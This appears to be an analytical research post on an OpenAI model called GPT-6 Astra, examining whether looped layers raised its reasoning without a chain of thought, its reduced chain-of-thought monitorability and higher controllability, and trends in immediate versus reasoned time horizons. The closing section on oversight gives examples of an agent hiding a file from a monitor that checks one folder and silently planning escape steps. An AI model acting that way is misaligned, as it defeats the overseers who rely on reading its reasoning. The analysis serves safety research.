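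That saving is much smaller than the 50% to 90% cited in Kahn (2026), *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*. Kahn, an editor at Fortune, attributes those figures to studies but doesn't name them. The SMELT estimate is better evidence because the comparison behind it is clear.

A model could get much better at immediate reasoning while improving only modestly at predicting text, because most words in ordinary text are easy to predict without a long chain of steps. None of these studies tested a model close to Astra's ability, so they show that looping can help but not how much it helped Astra.

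### What OpenAI has said about Astra

Two days before Astra's release, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra is highly likely to be looped but considers this unconfirmed. In the published statement that Raschka quotes, Pachocki doesn't mention loops. He puts the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit that description.

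Even if the statement is true, Astra could be up to four times as deep as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. "Within a factor of two" covers anything from half of GPT-4's depth to twice it, so Sol could be at the bottom of that range and Astra at the top. OpenAI hasn't said where either model falls.

OpenAI researchers have also said that architecture didn't cause changes in Astra's chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said monitorability had fallen because models had become more intelligent, not because of "architecture changes". Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the chain of thought what a model is doing. Pachocki made a similar claim, but about the general decline of chain-of-thought monitoring.

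In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in controllability "are not differentially due to any architectural changes". Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as alternating capital and small letters or thinking about something unrelated. OpenAI doesn't make the same claim about Astra's greater ability to answer without a chain of thought.

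OpenAI did measure a large change in controllability. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, these are the shares in which each model followed the instruction:

| Model | Instruction followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI adds that Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good results. It had not seen this in earlier models. A model's architecture normally stays the same during this stage, so the rise must come from training. But the architecture may affect how much a model gains from the same training. OpenAI also found that controllability and no-CoT ability rose together.

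Monitorability is linked to no-CoT ability more directly. OpenAI found that most of the decline in monitorability came from Astra writing shorter chains that left out the evidence a reader needs, and sometimes writing none. On several tests, the gap between Astra and Sol largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, though it remained on two. A model that can do more before writing has less need to write, so if looping increased Astra's no-CoT ability, it would also have lowered its monitorability, even if OpenAI is right that greater ability was the immediate cause.

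Redwood considers the cause of the decline unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

### Is looping the same as adding layers?

Raschka argues in a short note that reused layers add hidden computation "just as ordinary transformer layers do", and that making a model larger does too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80% more tokens than the larger Sol to reach similar performance, yet he doubts many people worry about Sol being harder to read. He credits Astra's success mainly to better training methods and data.

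Rohan Subramani, who wrote the 24 multi-step questions described earlier, now leans towards thinking that looping especially helps hidden reasoning, even when the total depth is limited, because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. He had wondered how Astra could solve half-hour competition problems immediately with a depth so close to GPT-4's, and first guessed that OpenAI had trained it on the test problems. He found this much less likely after Astra did well on questions he had just invented.

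Suppose the invented model identifies someone's spouse at layer 35 but stores birthplaces at layer 25, the ordering problem described earlier. On its second pass, the looped model returns to layer 25 with the spouse's name and can retrieve the birthplace. An ordinary 100-layer model has the same depth but would need a second copy of the birthplace in a later layer.

This could plausibly let looping beat the same number of ordinary layers on chains of facts. It fits the finding that looping leaves memory capacity unchanged, since the model stores no extra facts and only gets more chances to use the ones it has. But the order in which facts are stored probably isn't the whole problem, since Llama 3 8B failed to link invented facts even after researchers trained it to store them in the right order.

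Astra also improved on tasks that need few stored facts, such as coloured-grid puzzles and chains of facts supplied in the prompt. The idea extends to those tasks if layers store operations as well as facts. A layer that compares two numbers on the first pass could compare two different ones on the second.

Astra's broad improvement is harder to explain by looping alone. Compared with GPT-5.5, its error rate fell by about as much on tests that mainly require recall or a few steps as on those its testers class as serial. If looping mainly helps with multi-step reasoning, as *Beyond Parameters* suggests, larger size or better training probably contributed as well. Looping could still have had a large effect on the serial tests, because errors on different tests can have different causes.

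Subramani objects that "more intelligent" isn't an explanation. Something specific must let Astra retrieve and combine more facts before it answers, and an equally intelligent model could do those steps in writing. The objection is strong, and Opus 4.5's lower multi-hop score supports it. But the mechanism could come from training as well as from loops. A model might learn to store facts in more useful places, or to combine several steps into one.

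### Could the hidden depth grow with the length of the text?

Astra's depth could also be much greater than its number of layer steps suggests. Each layer of a transformer saves information about every token in a store called the KV cache, so that later tokens can use it. A looped model normally keeps a separate cache for each pass, so on its first pass, a new token can use only what earlier tokens produced on their first pass.

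If all the passes shared one store, the model might start processing a new token with results that had taken three passes to produce at an earlier token. It could then run three more passes on them and store the outcome for the next token. The longest hidden chain would therefore grow with every token, including filler. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the store between passes. This halved the store's memory use, but the model performed worse, so they released the version with separate stores.

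*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test designed with this possibility in mind. The tester gave models short programs that change several variables line by line and asked for the final value of one variable. Astra used no reasoning tokens, and its 50% horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times that of GPT-4. The tester finds the result surprising given Pachocki's statement but accepts that it proves nothing by itself.

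A horizon seven times as long doesn't require seven times the depth. A model can combine lines such as "d = d + 3" and "d = d + 5" before it knows what d is, working in rounds as it can with a chain of facts supplied in the prompt. Following a program seven times as long then takes only about three more rounds. GPT-4 may also have used its layers less efficiently. The result is therefore consistent with either a shared store or a model of ordinary depth that has learned a better method.

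Filler tokens could help to tell these apart. If hidden results can build up from one token to the next, filler should let Astra follow longer chains in which every step needs the result of the one before. Subramani's six-hop question, which Astra answered correctly in 20% of attempts without filler, would be a reasonable place to start. Improvement on that question alone wouldn't be enough, since filler can help ordinary transformers too. But if the longest chain Astra could follow kept growing with the amount of filler, that would be hard to explain any other way.

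### Which comparison would separate the causes?

The cleanest experiment would be to train all three models in the earlier table on the same data, with the same reinforcement learning, and test them under the strict condition. Comparing the two ordinary models would show the effect of adding layers, which also adds parameters. Comparing the looped model with the ordinary 100-layer one would show whether reusing layers is better or worse than having new ones, at equal depth and computation. If Raschka's view is right, these two should score similarly, though the ordinary model might do better on obscure facts. If Subramani's hypothesis is right, the looped model should do better on chains of facts, as long as both models know each fact separately.

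To measure the effect of training, researchers would test each model, looped or ordinary, at several points during reinforcement learning. If no-CoT accuracy rose steeply in both kinds, training could explain Astra's jump without loops. If it rose steeply only in the looped model, training and architecture would both be part of the cause, and it would make little sense to ask which mattered more.

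OpenAI could do some of this with Astra itself. It already has versions from different stages of training, since it tracked controllability across them. If OpenAI trained Astra to work with different numbers of passes, it could also remove some passes and see which scores fall. A model trained with a fixed number might stop working properly when a pass is removed, so a low score would be hard to interpret.

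Outsiders could run the strict tests on GPT-6 Sol, which is from the same generation as Astra but has much lower controllability. If its no-CoT scores were close to GPT-5.6 Sol's, the cause of the jump would have to be something that Astra has and GPT-6 Sol lacks. That would narrow down the possible causes only if OpenAI also disclosed how the two models differ.

The public doesn't yet know how many layers or parameters Astra has, how many of those parameters each token uses, which layers repeat or how often. It also doesn't know whether the passes share a store or whether GPT-5.6 Sol was looped too. The system card mentions diverse training data and reinforcement learning but not how much of either was used. According to Raschka, Nvidia's chief executive has said that OpenAI was training Astra on about 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, but the model's size can't be worked out from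 this without the length of the training run. Pachocki has promised more details of the architecture. The most useful would be the depths of Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4, all counted in the same way.

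## Is the gap to reasoned answers narrowing or widening?

The answer depends on the measure. On familiar tests such as GPQA Diamond, the gap between immediate and reasoned scores shrank sharply from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. But for years before Astra, time horizons grew faster with reasoning than without it. Astra may have interrupted that trend, though nobody has measured both of its time horizons on the same tasks.

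### Why the two measures can disagree

On a fixed test, the gap is the reasoned score minus the immediate score. It can't be larger than the share of questions the model gets wrong when it answers immediately, and it equals that share once the reasoned score reaches 100%. After that, better reasoning can't widen the gap, and each point gained on immediate answers narrows it by a point.

Take three generations of an invented model. From each generation to the next, the immediate horizon grows tenfold and the reasoned horizon twentyfold, so the ratio between them doubles. Assume again that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The gaps are in percentage points, with the immediate and reasoned scores in brackets:

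| Generation | Immediate horizon | Reasoned horizon | Ratio | Gap on 10-minute tasks | Gap on 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 10 | 41 (9%, 50%) | 1 (0.2%, 2%) |
| Second | 10 minutes | 3.3 hours | 20 | 45 (50%, 95%) | 23 (2%, 25%) |
| Third | 1.7 hours | 67 hours | 40 | 9 (91%, 99.8%) | 73 (14%, 87%) |

By the third generation, written reasoning hardly matters on 10-minute tasks but matters more than ever on 10-hour tasks. Both results are correct, but only the ratio of horizons describes the models without depending on the task length tested.

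The ratio is much harder to measure because it requires tasks long enough that a model sometimes fails them even with reasoning, and tasks short enough that the model sometimes succeeds without reasoning. One advantage of fixed tests is that scores with and without reasoning already exist for some of them.

### GPT-5.5 and Astra on the same tests

OpenAI also reports scores with reasoning enabled for three of the 37 benchmarks that testers ran on both models. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives that model's scores at the "xhigh" effort setting. For Astra, OpenAI lists the best score at any effort setting. The last column shows the immediate error rate divided by the reasoned one.

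| Test | Model | Immediate | With reasoning | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.5 | 64% | 93.6% | 30 | 5.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 96.0% | 7 | 2.8 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.5 | 28% | 95.0% | 67 | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 98.5% | 7 | 5.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 85.0% | 84 | 6.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6 Astra | 55% | 95.0% | 40 | 9.0 |

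In percentage points, the gap shrank by about three quarters on GPQA Diamond, nine tenths on ARC-AGI-1 and half on ARC-AGI-2. Almost all of this came from better immediate answers, which gained 25, 64 and 54 points. Reasoned answers gained only 2, 4 and 10 points, but they could have gained at most 15 on any of the three.

On ARC-AGI-2, the hardest of the three tests, the ratio of immediate errors to errors with reasoning rose. Astra made 55% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 when answering immediately and 67% fewer when reasoning. The gap therefore widened by this measure, but it narrowed when measured by the odds of success. GPT-5.5's odds were over 500 times as high with reasoning as without it, and Astra's were about 16 times as high. The GPT-5.5 figure is unstable because the model's immediate score is so close to zero that scoring 2% instead of 1% would halve the figure.

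On GPQA Diamond, all six models in OpenAI's comparison score between 92.6% and 96.0% with reasoning, although they come from three companies and differ widely on other tests. Some of the questions they still miss may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. If so, better reasoning can't raise the scores much further, and the gap will keep shrinking as long as immediate answers improve.

Filler tokens raise Astra's immediate score on this test by 3.7 points, which closes about half of the remaining gap, though the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 6.9 points.

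The two columns of scores come from different testers and probably from different questions. OpenAI doesn't state how many questions its figures are based on. It labels GPT-5.5's ARC-AGI scores "Verified", which suggests that the organisers checked them on private puzzles. The outside testers who measured immediate answers presumably had to use public ones. Public puzzles may be easier, and models may have seen their solutions in training, which helps immediate answers more than reasoned ones. Both problems would make the gap look smaller than it is.

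Chance could also explain part of the small gaps. Astra's immediate GPQA score, based on 188 questions, has a margin of error of about 4 points, more than half of the 7-point gap. The 40-point gap on ARC-AGI-2 is far too large for chance or a different selection of puzzles to explain.

### Harder questions keep the gap open

In the multi-hop test from January 2026, the gap depended on the number of steps. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the chains correctly with reasoning. Without it, Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4's 31% on two-hop questions, so written reasoning raised its accuracy by more than 60 points on questions that link only two facts.

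The evaluator didn't publish reasoned scores for Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-4. If 95% serves as a common ceiling, these are the distances left for immediate answers, again with the best prompt for each model:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 points | 91 points | at least 90 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 points | 61 points | about 90 points |

From one model to the other, the gap narrowed by 50 points on two-hop questions, by 30 on three-hop questions and hardly at all on four-hop questions. GPT-4 may not have reached 95% with reasoning, so its true gap could have been smaller. But the pattern across the columns doesn't depend on that, and it matches the invented example, in which the gap closes first on short tasks.

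The gap has probably widened on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 solved 35.4% of it with reasoning in April 2026. On a revised version of the set, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% and Astra 97.6%. Nobody has published scores for immediate answers to these problems, but they seem likely to be near zero for all three models, because the problems are much harder than those in school contests. If so, the gap widened to almost 100 points in the same months that it nearly closed on GPQA Diamond.

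### ARC-AGI-3 and the setting called "none"

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, appears to measure the gap directly on a hard new test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. ARC Prize gives a score for each level of reasoning effort under two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and sends the model's actions back.

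| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A model can still write a great deal when effort is set to "none", so the differences of 27.5 points in the Standard harness and about 2 in the other don't measure how much reasoning adds to an immediate answer. The Standard harness lets the model carry notes from one turn to the next, and Astra used them heavily. ARC Prize found notes that recorded the positions of objects, the rules of the game and unfinished plans, in a shorthand Astra had made up. One note listed several changes to two coloured mechanisms in the order Astra had to make them, and a written plan like that is a chain of thought at any effort setting.

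Even if the test forbade notes and allowed only an action on each turn, it would measure something different from answering a single question in one pass. A game lasts for many turns, each with new forward passes, so the model can try something, see the result and adjust. The board also stores the effects of the model's earlier decisions, much as written text does.

"None" also beat "low" by almost 18 points in the Standard harness, which is surprising if the settings simply add reasoning. One explanation is that this harness discards Astra's reasoning tokens between turns but keeps its notes. At "low", the model may do a little reasoning that is lost after each action. At "none", it has to put whatever it works out in its notes, where it can use it again. At the higher settings, it can think long enough to work things out afresh each turn. In the other harness, which preserves reasoning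 between turns, "low" scores slightly higher than "none", which fits this explanation. ARC Prize doesn't test it, and comparing the length of the notes at the two settings would be a good start.

The run at "none" cost $49,791 in the Standard harness, more than any other run and almost twice as much as the run at "max". It therefore involved a lot of text, but some of that was probably because Astra took more turns and receives the state of the game again on each one, so the costs don't settle the question.

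Keeping or discarding the reasoning can matter more than the effort setting. At low effort, changing the harness raised Astra's score by about 80 points. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old context instead of cutting it off.

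ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed, so they don't measure the share of games solved. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

Astra's score of 35.2% at "none" is still striking, given that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The large improvement in the months between them could have come from better exploration, more useful notes or better reasoning within a pass, and the scores can't distinguish between these.

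### The value of asking for a chain of thought

Comparing a model's score on a plain question with its score when also told to think step by step is similarly confusing. Newer models write out steps by default, so the instruction barely raises their scores, even on problems they couldn't solve without writing out steps.

The error can be large. Writing out the steps raised GPT-4o's score on grade-school word problems by 37 points. If it wrote them out nine times in ten when given a plain question, it would score about 92%, and asking for a chain of thought would seem to add only 4 points. A smaller gain from asking is therefore no evidence that immediate answers are catching up with reasoned ones.

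### How fast each horizon has grown

METR's time horizons with reasoning come from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while the no-CoT horizons come from puzzles, exam questions, contest mathematics and many other short tests. The ratio between them at a given date would therefore mostly reflect the difference in tasks. Growth rates are safer to compare. METR found similar exponential trends in other areas, which is some evidence that growth rates in one subject hold in others.

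Before Astra, the no-CoT horizon doubled about once a year. Two estimates for models that may reason appear earlier: 207 days for 2019 to 2025, and 131 days since 2023 on METR's updated tasks. Together they give:

| Doubling time with reasoning | Growth per year with reasoning | Growth per year without | Growth per year of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 2 times | 1.7 times |
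| 131 days | 6.9 times | 2 times | 3.4 times |

The ratio grew quickly on either estimate. Over three years, it would grow about 5-fold at the slower rate and about 41-fold at the faster one.

The yearly doubling is the least certain part of this comparison, because the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's 3.0-minute horizon reaches 62 minutes. If the true figure was 62 minutes and GPT-3's was about 3 seconds in May 2020, the horizon doubled just over ten times in six years, or once every 210 days. The horizon for immediate answers would then have grown about as fast as METR's longer trend but more slowly than its more recent one. So the ratio probably widened up to April 2026, and the main uncertainty is how fast.

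Some of the widening comes from tool use and software tuning rather than written reasoning. METR's agents can run programs, read the error messages and try again, and METR tunes the software around each model before a full test. A model that became better at using tools would get a longer horizon on METR's tasks even if its chain of thought were no more useful. The no-CoT tests allow none of this. The ratio therefore compares a model that answers at once with one that can reason and act, a wider contrast than the one between the two scores on GPQA Diamond. To isolate the value of the written steps, METR would have to remove the chain of thought and leave the tools.

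### Did Astra reverse the trend?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and Astra on 3 September, 133 days later. In that time, the estimated no-CoT horizon rose about sixfold, from 3.0 to 18.7 minutes. If the horizon with reasoning kept doubling every 131 days, it grew only twofold, and the ratio between the two horizons shrank by a factor of about three. That would undo roughly eleven months of widening at the faster of the two rates.

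The ratio still shrinks if Astra's true horizon is 8 minutes, the bottom of its testers' range, because that is 2.7 times the estimate for GPT-5.5. The uncertainty in GPT-5.5's horizon, however, could change the conclusion. If its true horizon was 9.3 minutes or more, a value well inside its interval, Astra's 18.7 minutes is at most a doubling and the ratio didn't shrink.

The UK AI Security Institute's figures for competition mathematics don't have that wide interval, though they have other problems. They rise 8.6-fold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. The two models were released at most eight months apart, and the reasoned trend, doubling every 131 days, would rise at most 3.6-fold in that time. Immediate answers therefore also seem to have outgrown the reasoned trend on this kind of problem, by a factor of at least 2.4.

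Both calculations set Astra's actual immediate horizon against the average pace of reasoned ones. But whatever OpenAI did to improve Astra may have lifted its reasoned answers above their trend too. OpenAI published results for Sol and Astra on the same tests with reasoning allowed, and some of them show very large gains:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
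| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 8.3 times |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 6.3 times |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 times |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 times |
| DeepSWE (software) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.1 times |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1.0 times |

For comparison, from the older GPT-5.5 to Astra, the odds that an immediate answer was right rose by a factor of 5.2 on competition mathematics and about 2.5 on average across the 37 benchmarks. The largest gains with reasoning are at least as large, and the smallest are close to zero. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, so an average of the table would mean little. But the results give no reason to think that Astra improved only at immediate answers.

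A measured horizon with reasoning would be better evidence. Starting from METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the reasoned horizon would have to reach about 75 hours to grow by the same factor as the immediate horizon did between GPT-5.5 and Astra. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no figure. METR therefore can't use these tasks to determine whether the reasoned horizon has grown as much as Astra's immediate one or far less.

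I think Astra probably narrowed the ratio on competition mathematics, where the jump in immediate answers is largest and shows up in two separate tests. Across the whole range of tasks, the evidence supports a fast rise in the immediate horizon but not a firm claim about the ratio. A single release can't show that the earlier, slower growth has ended for good.

### Which gap matters for oversight?

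People who supervise AI systems by reading their chains of thought need to know two things, and each measure of the gap is relevant to only one of them.

A widening ratio doesn't rule out small harmful acts planned without written reasoning. For example, an agent might notice that a monitor checks only one folder, and put a file somewhere else. If working this out would take a person four minutes, a model may be able to do it without writing out its reasoning, because the immediate horizon has passed four minutes. This is true whether the model can handle 12-hour or 75-hour tasks when it reasons.

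For large projects, the ratio is more informative. A model that can do days of work with reasoning but only minutes without it has to write down most of the reasoning such a project requires. It can repeatedly do the equivalent of several minutes of silent thinking, since every token brings a new forward pass. But to build on a conclusion across many steps, it normally has to leave that conclusion in its text, files or actions, where a monitor might find it.

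Readers of the Astra results disagreed about how long a time horizon would be worrying. One argued that even 4 minutes is enough for a model to consider escaping and choose harmless-looking steps towards it, and that an agent on a long task could do this repeatedly. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too short for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if the companies were reasonably competent and the measured horizons were real.

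OpenAI's tests fit both views. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, but on complex tasks Astra still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed.
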